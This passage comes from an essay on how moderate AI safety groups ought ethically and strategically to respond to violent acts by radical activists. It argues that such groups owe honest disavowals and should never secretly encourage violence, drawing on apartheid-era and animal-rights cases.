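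Private replies work better than a public statement unless about 63 percent of offices have connected the group with the radicals. The group should send only replies it would be willing to let its supporters read.

### What a group owes regardless of strategy

Moderate groups would be wrong to decide what to say about a firebomb by calculating whether it helps them. Even if an attack on an executive's home brought them more meetings and donations, that would give nobody the right to endanger the people inside without their consent. TheZvi thinks AI is likely to kill everyone and still allows no exceptions to his rule against violence. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says the attacks were contrary to the group's aims "but more to the point, they are morally wrong."

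Someone who judges acts only by their consequences would have to be confident that an attack would bring a large enough benefit to justify it. Survey experiments on invented groups can't give them that confidence.

A moderate group can benefit from violence without doing anything wrong. If frightened donors give more to a policy institute after an attack, returning their money would not help the victim. But the institute would be wrong to encourage the attack, or to keep quiet afterwards because the fear was useful.

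A moderate AI safety group may owe the public a disavowal of an attack by a radical, even if it loses supporters by making one. The duty is strongest when the attacker used the group's forum, when people could reasonably take the group's silence for approval, or when its words might dissuade the next attacker. An institute with no connection to the attacker owes less, though it loses very little by condemning the attack.

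A group can disavow someone's actions without abandoning him. When Stop AI denounced Sam Kirchner's alleged assault on a colleague, it also told him, "We care about you."

A nonviolent blockade is different because people disagree in good faith about whether it is wrong to break the law to prevent a great harm. A group that considers a blockade unwise but not immoral should say so. If it instead calls the blockade immoral because legislators want to hear that, it is lying to them and being unfair to the protesters.

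The African National Congress believes that both nonviolent action and armed struggle helped to end apartheid. In a 2013 paper on South Africa, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite concluded that moderates should not necessarily shun violent factions that already exist, but should not try to create them. Moderates who keep talking to militants may be able to restrain them and can still condemn what they do, but those who help to create a violent group share responsibility for its violence.

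Even the first half of this advice may not apply to AI. Most South Africans could not vote under apartheid, while people in democracies who worry about AI can vote, lobby and sue. Braithwaite's *Limits on violence; limits on responsive regulatory theory* also says that nonviolence with a violent flank is less effective than disciplined nonviolence. Chenoweth and Schock's data don't support so firm a conclusion, but Braithwaite's claim gives moderates no reason to want a violent flank.

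Charles Dobson wrote in his 2001 guide for community organisers that moderates have to denounce the extremists' actions as "irresponsible, immoral, and counterproductive", but that the most astute will also "quietly encourage" what he called "responsible extremism".

Moderates who encourage the same acts they denounce are being deceitful. Legislators would trust them because of a denunciation they did not mean, and activists would risk prison for allies who had planned to condemn them. Dobson may only have meant that moderates should denounce reckless acts and encourage careful ones. That would be honest if they were willing to admit to the encouragement, but then they would have no reason to keep it secret. Secret encouragement would also give their opponents a real connection to expose. If the radicals broke the law, prosecutors might treat the encouragement as evidence of a conspiracy,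 as they did in the case against the open organisers of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty.
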